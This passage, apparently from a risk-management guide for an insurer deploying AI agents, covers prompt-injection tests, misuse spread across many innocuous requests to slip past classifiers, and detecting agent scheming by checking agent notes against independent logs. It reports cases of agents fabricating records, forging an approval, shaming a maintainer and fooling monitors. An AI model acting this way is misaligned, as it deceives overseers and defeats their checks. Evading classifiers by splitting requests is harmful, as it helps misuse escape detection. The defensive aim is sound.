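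A serious capability test would also resemble an attack. OpenAI may investigate accounts that repeatedly try to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, and it can restrict, suspend or ban them. If the tester used the same account as the claims agent, a suspension would stop 3,300 tasks a day. The insurer could apply for vetted access through OpenAI's programme or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Even vetted access wouldn't reveal everything. Astra in Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a broader set of cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose.

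### What the insurer can test well

The insurer will learn far more by testing its own agent, because nobody else has its permissions, its payment system or its claims files.

Permissions are the easiest to test, and the best test doesn't involve the model. An engineer can log in with the agent's credentials and try to raise the payment limit, delete a log entry or reach an unapproved address. Asking the agent to raise its own limit is a weaker test, because even if it refuses, it might comply with a different prompt or after a model update. If the account lacks permission to change the limit, the agent can't change it with those credentials, whatever the prompt or model version.

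To test data access, the insurer can put a few fake medical records in folders that the agent has no reason to open and set an alert on each record. Any alert means that the agent, or someone using its account, has accessed data it shouldn't have.

Resistance to misuse takes more work to assess. The insurer receives documents from strangers every day, and any of them could contain hidden instructions to approve a payment. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against such attacks, ran 1,810 attacks on Astra. An attacker given 15 attempts per scenario succeeded in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios against Astra and 27 per cent against Sol. Those scenarios involved coding, tools and computer use in general, but the insurer can write attacks for its own claims forms.

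A deployer should not read too much into a clean test result. If staff submit 200 doctored claims and none succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate for claims of that kind is below about 1.5 per cent (a rule of thumb is three divided by the number of tests). If 100 hostile documents arrive each month, one or two could still succeed, and a clever fraudster may use a method that the staff didn't think of. The register entry therefore also requires human approval for payments over $10,000.

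The agent's instructions are also worth testing. In simulated workplaces full of ambiguous requests, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38 to 7.4 per cent when OpenAI added a policy stating when the model must ask for approval. Astra's rate fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to normal work, but they show how much such a policy can matter. The insurer could run its own doctored claims through the agent with and without one.

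### Following one dangerous request

Now suppose the coding agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2, which the insurer buys through Bedrock, and an employee wants to break into a hospital's patient records. Over two weeks, the employee sends 40 requests that each look like ordinary debugging, never asking for an attack, and assembles the answers at home.

The requests pass through the insurer's own software first. If the insurer keeps prompts, it has all 40 with the employee's name attached, probably the only record that identifies the employee. But its alerts are triggered by the agent's actions, such as attempting a blocked connection or making an unusual payment. This agent only writes text, so nobody will read the prompts until they have some other reason to.

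Anthropic's classifiers then check each request, on Bedrock and every other platform. They may block one that is too blatant, but the rest could pass because nothing is wrong with any of them on its own. OpenAI has a similar system for Astra, in which a fast classifier picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity and a slower model examines those and blocks the most dangerous answers. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine harmless-looking steps across sessions and accounts.

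Catching a pattern like this requires keeping the requests and looking at them together. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives this reason for keeping prompts and answers from the company's most capable models for at least 30 days by default. Automated systems scan the stored text. The rule took effect with the release of Fable 5. It applies on every platform that offers these models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

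Many firms had bought Claude on the condition that Anthropic not store their prompts, an arrangement called zero data retention. Such a firm must turn retention on in each workspace where it wants to use a covered model, but it can keep zero retention in its other workspaces. If the insurer bought directly from Anthropic, it could therefore use Fable for code and leave its medical claims on an older model with no retention.

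Anthropic has since offered two ways around the rule. Some customers can temporarily use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. The longer-term option is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced on 1 September and opened as a public beta in late November. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the monitoring data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls.

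| | Default retention | Zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live filters on each request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who stores prompts and answers for monitoring | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Nobody | The insurer, in its own cloud storage |
| Can automated checks connect the 40 requests? | Yes, while Anthropic keeps them | Not from stored text | Yes |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The insurer, if it notices | The insurer, after an alert |

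*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's beta as a way for zero-retention customers to spot misuse spread across many requests. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) says that Anthropic's system flags the misuse and the customer's staff investigate it. Wells Fargo helped shape the system, and its security chief said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". The Stack reported that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

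The new arrangement has a drawback for an insurer with a small security team. An alert about 40 debugging requests is useful only if the person who receives it can recognise an exploit split across them. Anthropic's investigators would be more likely to recognise it, because they see attempted misuse from many customers. But only the insurer can ask the employee's manager what the code was for.

Stolen logins are the other reason to keep data. Anthropic has seen criminals use business customers' credentials, and it says this misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The insurer's agent normally reads claims and repairs code in business hours, so a burst of hacking requests at 3 a.m. would stand out to anyone who had a month of its traffic to compare. But if the thief bypasses the insurer's software and sends requests straight to the model, those requests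 won't appear in the insurer's own prompt log.

### Whose account gets blocked, and who hears about it

If the insurer's staff and customers all share one account, a developer that detects misuse may have to act against all of them. OpenAI lets business customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request so that OpenAI can restrict one end user instead. Anthropic also accepts end-user IDs and asks customers to hash them, which replaces each name with a code that doesn't reveal it. Anthropic can then see that the same unnamed person sent all 40 requests, and the insurer can look up who it was.

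User identifiers matter more when outsiders can reach the agent. If a policyholder asks an insurer's claims chat how to make nerve gas, the insurer wants the developer to be able to block that person without suspending the whole service. Anthropic advises firms in this position to require an account before anyone can use Claude, and to consider limiting people to a fixed set of prompts or a particular body of documents. A claims chat that answers only questions about policies is of little use to someone trying to make a chemical weapon.

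Alerts to customers are still new, and what they cover varies. OpenAI's business customers can set up a webhook, which automatically sends a message to their own security systems when there are signs that the model is acting outside its instructions. OpenAI doesn't describe this as a warning about employees who misuse the model. Its listed responses to misuse apply to the account and range from extra monitoring to a ban, so the insurer might first learn of the problem from a blocked request or a suspension.

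The webhook also depends on how the insurer's programmers connected the agent. OpenAI doesn't run this monitoring on Astra in its older Chat Completions interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In the newer Responses interface, monitoring covers requests that have no lasting conversation identifier and can send alerts about them, but it can't combine them into one history or automatically pause the conversation. Customers with zero data retention may get an alert without a detailed explanation, because OpenAI hasn't kept the material needed to write one. A risk manager who lists "developer's monitoring" as an inherited control should therefore ask the engineers which interface the agent uses.

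### When nobody else is watching

If the insurer ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the 40 requests would stay on its systems, and it could detect them only through its own log. An employee who can copy the model's files could avoid that log by running the model at home.

In exchange, the insurer can test the model as hard as it likes without a developer suspending its account. With enough skill, it can also retrain the model not to refuse, which gives a better measure of capability than any hosted service allows. Attackers can retrain the model too, so the insurer should give very little weight in its risk register to the safeguards that shipped with an open-weight model.

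The model also stays the same until the insurer replaces it, so test results remain valid for longer, although better tools can make the same model more capable. If researchers later discover that it can do something dangerous, the developer can publish a warning but has no way to find everyone with a copy. The insurer would need to watch for such warnings itself and ask whether any of its software suppliers have built an open-weight model into their products.

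### If an update crossed a cyber threshold

An insurer that moved from Sol to Astra in September 2026 went through this change. Four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It made the announcement within about a day of reaching that conclusion, so anyone at the insurer whose job was to read OpenAI's announcements had time to prepare.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold for a Claude customer to watch, but its list of covered models is a reasonable substitute. Anthropic adds a model when its capabilities are a substantial step up and raise the risk from misuse, and it dates each entry. It added Fable 5.2, for example, on 9 November. An entry doesn't specify which capability grew, so it should prompt the insurer to read the system card.

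Without these announcements, the insurer would notice little, since its claims decisions would probably look much the same. Its programmers might find that the agent fixed bugs faster, refused more security repairs or stopped in the middle of a task. They could easily attribute the faster fixes to a better product, and the refusals and stoppages to an overcautious filter. The insurer could not tell from its logs that the agent could now break into a hardened system, because no claim requires the agent to do so.

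The change would still affect the insurer's own controls. The risk owner had rated a break-in as less likely because of the network restriction. Firms often enforce such restrictions with an egress proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic. OpenAI tested its models on 22 targets, including three egress proxies. Sol got through none of the proxies, and Astra got through one. After the update, the insurer's software would still show the restriction in green, although the model might now be able to get past it.

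## Whether a deployer can detect scheming

Staff doing ordinary claims work have little chance to notice a dangerous capability, but they could well come across scheming. An agent working on any claims file can record a check it never made, and the evidence will be in the insurer's own systems. To find it, staff have to know which records to compare, and they may be looking for a handful of cases among 100,000 tasks a month.

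### Concealment and goals need different evidence

Scheming combines an unintended goal with concealment, and a deployer can test for concealment much more easily than for the goal. In the case of the storm-damaged roof that the insurer paid for twice, the agent wrote in the file that it had checked for duplicates. Staff can compare that note with the action log. If the agent searched earlier claims but misread an error message, it made a mistake. If the log contains no such search, the note is false and a misreading can't explain it.

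*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, draws a similar line. The researchers had an AI model compare what each agent told its user with the tool outputs and logs. They counted a reported result with no source as fabrication, even if nothing in the record showed what the agent believed. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a design, but the question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent wrote up a dozen decisions, attributed them to the user, and saved them in the project for other agents to follow.

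The insurer can infer little about the agent's goal from a false note. The agent might have a drive to close claims quickly, or it might be repeating a sentence that usually appears in finished files. To distinguish these, the insurer could run copies of old claims through the agent in a test system and mark half of them for audit. Suppose the agent skipped the check in 30 of 200 unmarked claims but only 2 of 200 marked ones. Random error would be unlikely to explain the difference, but the difference still wouldn't prove a hidden goal, because the word "audit" might prompt the agent to be more thorough. A clean result would prove even less, since the agent might have recognised the test.

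A deployer also can't determine whether an agent was scheming by asking for its reasons, because a model accused of lying may give a plausible motive whether or not it had one.

### What the insurer can see

| Evidence | Does the insurer have it? | What it could show about the roof claim |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Yes, if it keeps one | Whether the agent searched for earlier claims |
| The agent's account of its work | Yes | What the agent told staff it had done |
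| Real state of the systems | Yes | How many payments went out, and when |
| The agent's full reasoning | Not with the main hosted models | Whether the agent considered the search and decided to skip it |
| Training history | No | Whether training rewarded speed over checking |
| Other customers' cases | No | Whether the same model skips checks elsewhere |

The first three rows cover concealment fairly well. Most of the evidence about goals is in the last three.

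Reasoning is the most valuable of the missing items, and developers' current documentation shows that customers get little of it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic omits it unless the customer asks for it. An insurer that kept the default settings would therefore get an empty field instead of the reasoning. The insurer also can't rely on asking the agent to write out its reasoning in its answer, because Anthropic warns that the model may refuse.

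OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement. Customers don't see the raw reasoning. They have to opt in to summaries, and OpenAI may first require them to verify their organisation. That page covers models older than Astra, but the same summary option appears in the Astra instructions from Vercel, a cloud company that passes requests to several developers' models. Google also offers summaries of its model's raw thoughts, according to *Gemini thinking*.

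Open-weight models are the exception. A user on OpenAI's developer forum noted in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning. An insurer that ran such a model itself could keep all of the reasoning.

Anthropic says it summarises reasoning to prevent misuse, but this makes it harder for customers to investigate. A summary might read "checked the claim history and approved payment" when the raw reasoning was less tidy, and the insurer couldn't compare the two. Even raw reasoning is limited as evidence, because it doesn't always reflect what drives a model's behaviour, and Astra has some control over what it writes there. A suspicious summary is a good reason to check the action log, but the log is still worth checking when the summary is reassuring.

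Outside investigators have sometimes had much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how the companies used and monitored AI. Participation was voluntary, and any of the four could have withdrawn without the public hearing about it. No insurer could expect comparable access.

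### 698 incidents from X

Most deployers don't disclose their agents' mistakes, but individual users often post them online. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, used these posts to look for scheming outside the laboratory.

The researchers collected 3.39 million posts from X, dated between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap AI model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, which the study treats as transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each one, including the text in screenshots, and scored it from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which scheming or something related to it was more plausible than a mundane explanation.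 When in doubt, the model was to assume an ordinary error. In all, 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

Nearly three-quarters of these, 516, scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus slightly more than the experts had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had picked Opus 4.6 from nine models using the same 52 posts, so the 0.77 is probably a little high.

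The study calls the 698 incidents "scheming-related", a much wider term than scheming. It also covers open misaligned behaviour and covert behaviour without a misaligned goal, on the grounds that either could be a precursor to scheming. For example, in the top-scoring incident, the only one to score 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. This was manipulative and took several steps, and nothing in the agent's instructions called for it. But the agent did it in public, and the study lists it under misalignment, not scheming.

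Some lower-scoring incidents look more like the insurer's problem. In one, Claude wrote itself a fake instruction authorising the release of a website, released the site and then told the user that they had given the instruction. In another, a coding agent repeatedly said it had fixed a dashboard fault and then invented data to make the fix appear to work. If the claims agent did something similar, the file might contain a fake approval from a manager.

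Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in talk about scheming doesn't explain the whole rise. During those months, developers released several agents that were more capable, and more people used them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues can't separate these causes from changes in how people report incidents, and they don't conclude that models had become more inclined to scheme.

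The researchers found no catastrophic case. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, with some exceptions, such as an agent deleting a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. They add that limited ability, such as misreading an instruction, may explain the worst incidents better than covert pursuit of a goal.

The sample is skewed. People on X who post about AI are often programmers, so coding agents are probably over-represented. Confidentiality may prevent employees from sharing transcripts, and an insurer would certainly not post a customer's claims file. Most importantly, the collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it omits cases where an agent successfully hid its conduct from its user. The study also doesn't count the interactions in which nothing went wrong, so the insurer can't turn the study's figures into a rate for its own agent.

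### METR's two scales

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller catalogue with more detail on each case. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. The total was still 44 after the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) defines the two scales on which METR scores each incident. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended, for instance by getting round a safeguard or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions, such as lying to the user or discouraging them from looking into a false statement. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They range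 from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting an active investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down.

The scales suit a deployer because they measure conduct, so staff don't have to work out the agent's ultimate goal. The false note about the roof would score low on overreach, since the agent stayed within its claims work, but above zero on deception. A coding agent that entered a supplier's server and openly reported doing so would score high on overreach and zero on deception. That report would let the insurer's network team deal with the coding agent quickly. The false note could go unnoticed until the policyholder's bank statement turned up in a dispute.

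Of METR's 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents. That is encouraging for the insurer if it does this monitoring.

The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is. METR chose 18 of the incidents because they were interesting, from more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards. That number reflects how much Anthropic publishes and doesn't mean that Claude misbehaves more than rival models. Two came anonymously from companies. METR can't rule out that companies missed or didn't disclose much more severe incidents.

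METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The insurer is therefore far more likely to encounter an agent that pretends to have completed a check than one that plans to escape.

### Five cases in 100,000 tasks

Nobody has measured how often a claims agent schemes. The closest figures come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which counts incidents in ordinary coding sessions. In its public dataset, 1.8 per cent of sessions contained severe overselling, meaning seriously misleading claims about the work. In 1.9 per cent, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by merging code that nobody had approved. If the insurer's 40,000 monthly coding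 tasks resembled those sessions, about 720 a month would include severe overselling. Some of those cases might not be scheming, because the researchers didn't require evidence that the agent meant to mislead, although they didn't count a claim as severe if the agent seemed to believe it.

Suppose five of the insurer's 100,000 monthly tasks involve scheming. The insurer buys a monitor, an AI model that reads each task's record and flags anything suspicious. The monitor catches 80 per cent of the tasks that involve scheming and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest.

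| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No scheming | 500 | 99,495 | 99,995 |
| Total | 504 | 99,496 | 100,000 |

Only 4 of the 504 alarms (0.8 per cent) are real, so staff would investigate 125 false alarms for each real one. At 20 minutes each, the 504 alarms would take 168 hours a month to investigate, which is about one full-time job. After a few weeks of false alarms, the person doing it might well start closing tickets without reading them.

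The number of alarms would also be useless as a warning sign. Without any scheming, the monitor would still raise about 500 alarms a month, and that total would vary by about 20 through chance, so four extra alarms caused by scheming would not be noticeable.

Improving the catch rate barely helps, because even if the monitor caught all five cases, only 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but the monitor would have to go from wrongly flagging 1 task in 200 to about 1 in 25,000 for half of its alarms to be real.

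The 80 per cent is also an assumption, and may be too high for a cheap monitor. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one while another model monitored them for signs of it. Detection depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. An insurer that runs Fable 5.2 and saves money by using a small model to monitor it should expect to miss more scheming.

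Manual sampling doesn't solve the problem. Even if staff reviewed 1,000 random tasks a month and recognised scheming every time, they would find a case only once every 20 months on average.

### One case in ten months

Now suppose scheming is much rarer, at one case per million tasks. The insurer would expect one case every ten months. Each month, a developer serving 10,000 customers of the same size would handle a billion tasks and expect 1,000 cases.

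| At one case per million tasks | The insurer | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Expected cases | 1 in ten months | 1,000 a month |
| Real alarms from the same monitor | 1 in about twelve months | 800 a month |
| False alarms a month | 500 | 5 million |

The difference matters most when a model changes. If a new version schemed twice as often, the insurer would expect 2.4 cases a year instead of 1.2, and it could easily see one or two under either version. The developer's cases would rise from 1,000 a month to 2,000, and it could notice the increase within days if it had a reliable way to count them.

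Pooling doesn't make the alarms more accurate, however. The developer would have more than 6,000 false alarms for each real one, the same ratio as the insurer. But it would also have enough real cases to learn from, while the insurer would have only one and nothing to compare it with. Once the developer's investigators confirm that an agent recorded a duplicate check it never made, they can search for the same pattern across other customers and earlier versions, and look for a cause in training.

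Developers do work at roughly this scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Many of these episodes may have nothing to do with scheming.

A developer also lacks some of the evidence. It may not have the records of customers who chose zero retention, and it can't check the insurer's claims database, which would show that the search was never run. If 30 insurers each found one false note and treated it as a software bug, the developer might never learn that there were 30. Pooling evidence works best when customers report what only they can check, and they need somewhere to send those reports.

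### Checks that avoid the false-alarm problem

The insurer can avoid much of the arithmetic problem by comparing facts instead of judging whether behaviour is suspicious. Whenever the agent writes that it checked for duplicates, a simple program can check whether the claims database's log contains a search for that policy number. The program needs no AI, costs almost nothing to run and can cover every claim.

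Suppose this catches only three of the five monthly cases but wrongly flags only two tasks in 100,000, because of missing log entries. Staff would get five alarms a month, three of them real. The monitor caught one more case but raised 498 more false alarms.

The same approach works for many of the agent's statements:

- If the agent reports that tests passed, the test system should have a record of the run and its result.
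- If a file contains a manager's approval, the approval should have come from the manager's account.
- If the agent reports one payment, the bank's record should show one payment.
- If the agent reports that it changed only one file, the code repository should agree.

Comparing records can't assess the agent's judgement, because every record may match even if the agent consistently values storm damage a little too generously. To detect this, the insurer could have experienced staff decide a sample of claims without seeing the agent's decisions, then check whether the agent's valuations are consistently higher or lower than theirs. Consistent overpayment might result from bias, poor instructions or a hidden goal, but the insurer would want to correct it whatever the cause.

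The AI monitor is still useful as a second step. Staff could run it on tasks where a comparison has failed or the agent has hit a block, since scheming should be far more common among those tasks than among all 100,000.

Detecting scheming depends on records that the agent can't change. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, Rein (2026) says that agents are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. He argues that companies should nevertheless treat the systems that record and display an agent's behaviour as critical to security, and treat whatever the agent writes as untrusted. This seems right, because a firm that waits to protect its logs until an agent has erased one will have lost the evidence it needed to notice the misbehaviour.

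The database, payment system and firewall should write the important log entries themselves, so that the record doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. They should send copies to storage where entries can be added but not altered, and which the agent's credentials can't access. The insurer's regular permission tests should cover this storage too.

Companies with far more expertise than the insurer have had trouble detecting scheming. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning. It therefore thinks current models, which plan in reasoning that a developer can read, would find it very hard to do the same. The insurer can't read that reasoning,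 so it needs separate logs more than a developer does.

### Keeping the evidence

When a comparison fails, the natural reaction is to have the agent fix the file. This destroys evidence, because the agent may overwrite the false note, and whoever investigates later will find a correct record and a vague ticket. Staff should first suspend the agent's access to the affected systems, or at least to the claim, and save:

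- the action log and the separate logs from the database, payment system and firewall
- the full prompts and answers, including any documents that the agent read
- the agent's instructions, permissions and settings at the time
- the exact model version, and the name of any older model that the service switched to
- the reasoning summary, if the insurer had turned summaries on
- a copy of the claims file and payment record before anyone corrects them.

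The encrypted reasoning is also worth saving, in case a developer agrees to decrypt it for an investigation. Claude's responses carry an encrypted copy of the full reasoning even when the readable field is empty, and OpenAI can return something similar on request. The insurer can't decrypt either. On their pages about these copies, both companies describe them as a way for the model to continue a conversation, and neither offers to decrypt them for an investigation.

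The delay before errors are found is a bigger problem than storage. A duplicate payment might not come to light until a year-end audit, and by then the developer may have deleted its copy of the records, if it kept one. The insurer should therefore keep its own records for at least as long as its claims errors usually take to surface. Because claims files contain medical details, it could keep the full text for a few months under tight access rules, and keep the action log, which contains less information about policyholders, for several years.

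### Escalating without proving intent

Many of these incidents may involve no hidden goal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. It labels 43 per cent as overeagerness, in which the agent does more than the user asked for, and rates only 3.4 per cent as severe. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) argues that calling agents "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is blurred, especially for models whose abilities are uneven.

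A manager could reasonably conclude from this that the roof claim should be classed as a software bug. Treating every false note as scheming would waste time and, after a few dozen false alarms, make staff sceptical of the next warning. The insurer would also be claiming more than it could know, because it has neither the agent's reasoning nor its training history.

But the insurer can act without settling the agent's motive. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, written after agents in a UK government test went beyond their instructions, points out that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage". An over-persistent agent that gets past a block exposes the same weak control as a scheming one. And if staff had to prove intent before escalating, they would almost never escalate, because the developer holds most of the proof.

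The agent's motive matters for the permanent remedy, but the first steps are the same whatever the motive. Staff limit the agent's access, save the records and find out whether it was following instructions from a person or a document.

The insurer could therefore base its rule on the agent's conduct. A task would go to IT security if the agent made a baseless report that the records contradict, continued after an instruction to stop, used access that nobody had given it, or changed a log, control or approval. If the agent only misread an error message, the task would stay with the team that runs the agent, unless such misreadings kept happening.

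Even this rule could produce hundreds of tickets a month if coding agents oversell their work as often as they appear to in the public sessions. IT security could group the tickets by pattern and investigate one or two of each kind. For example, a developer would find a single report of 40 false notes about duplicate checks far more useful than 40 separate complaints.

A ticket that reads "The agent recorded a duplicate check that it did not run" is more useful than one that reads "The agent is scheming." The insurer can prove that the check wasn't run, and an engineer at the developer can investigate with the full reasoning. The developer could dispute a claim of scheming, and the insurer doesn't have the evidence to prove it.

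## How a deployer can report a warning sign

A well-worded ticket about a false note helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. That can be a manager at the insurer with the authority to restrict the agent, or an engineer at the developer who can read the model's full reasoning. The engineer is much harder to reach.

### From the claims desk to the developer

Suppose the insurer buys Claude through Bedrock and moved its agent to Fable 5.2 on 16 November 2026. At 10:10 on Monday 30 November, a policyholder phones to say that the insurer has paid $4,800 twice for one roof. The claims handler opens the file and finds a note where the agent recorded that it had searched for earlier claims and found none. The handler opens a ticket that mentions the note and the two payments, and doesn't ask the agent to explain or correct anything.

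The team leader blocks the agent from that claim and saves the records. An engineer in IT security then looks for the search in the claims database's log and doesn't find it. The insurer hasn't yet automated this comparison between the agent's records and the log, so the engineer writes a short script and runs it over the past four weeks. Since the change of model, the agent has handled about 28,000 claims tasks and recorded 23 searches that it never ran. In the two weeks before the change, it recorded two such searches. All 23 come from the 400 or so claims with more than 40 photographs, and three of the 23 cases ended in a second payment.

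The head of IT security then triages the problem, deciding how urgent it is and who needs to know. Nobody told the agent to skip the search, none of the claims documents contained hidden instructions, and the agent stayed within its permissions. But the false notes are still appearing, so the head of IT security stops the agent from drafting payments and lets it keep summarising documents, while staff decide claims by hand. This is expensive at 2,000 claims tasks a day, so the insurer has to decide in advance who may order it.

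The insurer then contacts AWS and Anthropic on the same day. AWS can check for a fault in its service, such as lost calls to the claims database, but it can't explain why the model wrote the note. Anthropic can investigate the model, but it may keep the transcripts for only 30 days. If the first false note dates from 17 November, its transcript could be deleted after 17 December. If the insurer had bought its claims tool from a software company, it would need to tell that company too, because the company's instructions to the model might be the cause.

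The table below is an illustration of how the insurer might set this out in advance. Legal deadlines may be shorter.

| Trigger | Owner | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record contradicts something the agent wrote | Whoever notices | 1 hour | Team leader |
| Nobody instructed the agent to do it, or the agent used access it had not been given | IT security engineer on call | 4 hours | Head of IT security, who can restrict the agent |
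| The same false record appears three or more times, or the agent gets past a block | Head of IT security | 2 working days | Reseller and developer |
| The agent may have harmed someone outside the company | Chief operating officer | 1 hour | Developer, reseller, the people affected and any authority the law names |
| The developer has sent no useful answer | Head of IT security | 10 working days after the report | Account manager, then an outside coordinator |

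### Routes into the main developers

The insurer's easiest contacts are its vendor's support desk and account manager, if the contract provides them. Both know the insurer and can open a ticket at once, but a support desk mostly deals with outages, bills and error messages, and an account manager's main job is to sell. The insurer should ask both, before anything goes wrong, who handles reports about a model's behaviour.

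Even specialists find the other routes confusing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, or which one applied to a particular flaw. Most of the well-known programmes are bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for finding flaws, and many of these do not cover the model's own behaviour.

| Route | Who may use it | Does it cover model behaviour? | Is an answer promised? |
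|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise support or account manager | Customers whose contract includes it | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Anthropic's "usersafety" mailbox | Users of its services | Yes | Its description gives no such promise |
| Anthropic's "modelbugbounty" mailbox | Anyone who finds a safety problem | Yes, including jailbreaks | No |
| Anthropic's public bug bounty | Security researchers | No | Acknowledgement within three business days |
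| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | A review, with no time given |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply | Some harmful actions by agents, but not jailbreaks | The announcement gives no time |
| Google's in-product feedback | Users of the product | Yes | No |
| Google's AI reward programme | Security researchers | No | A panel decides on rewards |
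| SpaceXAI's "safety" mailbox | Anyone with a model issue | Yes | No known promise |

Anthropic gives the clearest address for reporting the false notes. Its *Voluntary Commitments* invites users of its services to report safety issues, jailbreaks and similar concerns to the "usersafety" mailbox. An older Anthropic description mentions only users of Claude.ai and the Claude API, so a Bedrock customer might wonder whether it qualifies. Anthropic's public bug bounty policy gives a second address, the "modelbugbounty" mailbox, which has no such limit. The bounty itself is for flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Emails about model behaviour must contain enough detail for Anthropic to replicate the problem. The three-day acknowledgement applies to reports of security vulnerabilities.

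In its bounty policy, Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. An insurer that found a security hole in Anthropic's software might need to warn its reseller or a regulator before getting that confirmation, so the insurer's lawyers should read the policy before anyone submits a report.

OpenAI's public programme fits the insurer's problem better than most bounties do. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers harmful actions by "an agentic OpenAI product" if the report shows plausible and material harm. It also accepts attacks in which hidden text hijacks someone's agent, if they work at least half the time. OpenAI's coding tool Codex clearly counts as an OpenAI product, but a claims agent that the insurer built on OpenAI's programming interface may not. In that case, the insurer could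 try OpenAI's separate form for reporting content, which Longpre and colleagues describe as open to general users and developers.

The half-the-time rule would also exclude many signs of scheming. The insurer's agent, for example, skipped the search in only about 6 per cent of the claims with many photographs. A researcher with a hijacking attack that rarely works can improve it before reporting, but the insurer has no reason to make its agent misbehave more often.

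Google's reward programme excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google wants people to report these through the feedback functions in its products, with details of the model and the context. Someone chatting with Gemini can do this, but an agent that drafts payments in the background has no feedback button unless the insurer's programmers build one, and that button would send the feedback to the insurer, not to Google.

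### What the contract can add

Some published terms mention safety reports. A clause in Anthropic's usage policy, copied in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, asks customers to notify the company through the "usersafety" mailbox or a feedback button if they believe an output is inaccurate, biased or harmful. The clause sets no deadline for the customer and does not commit Anthropic to reply.

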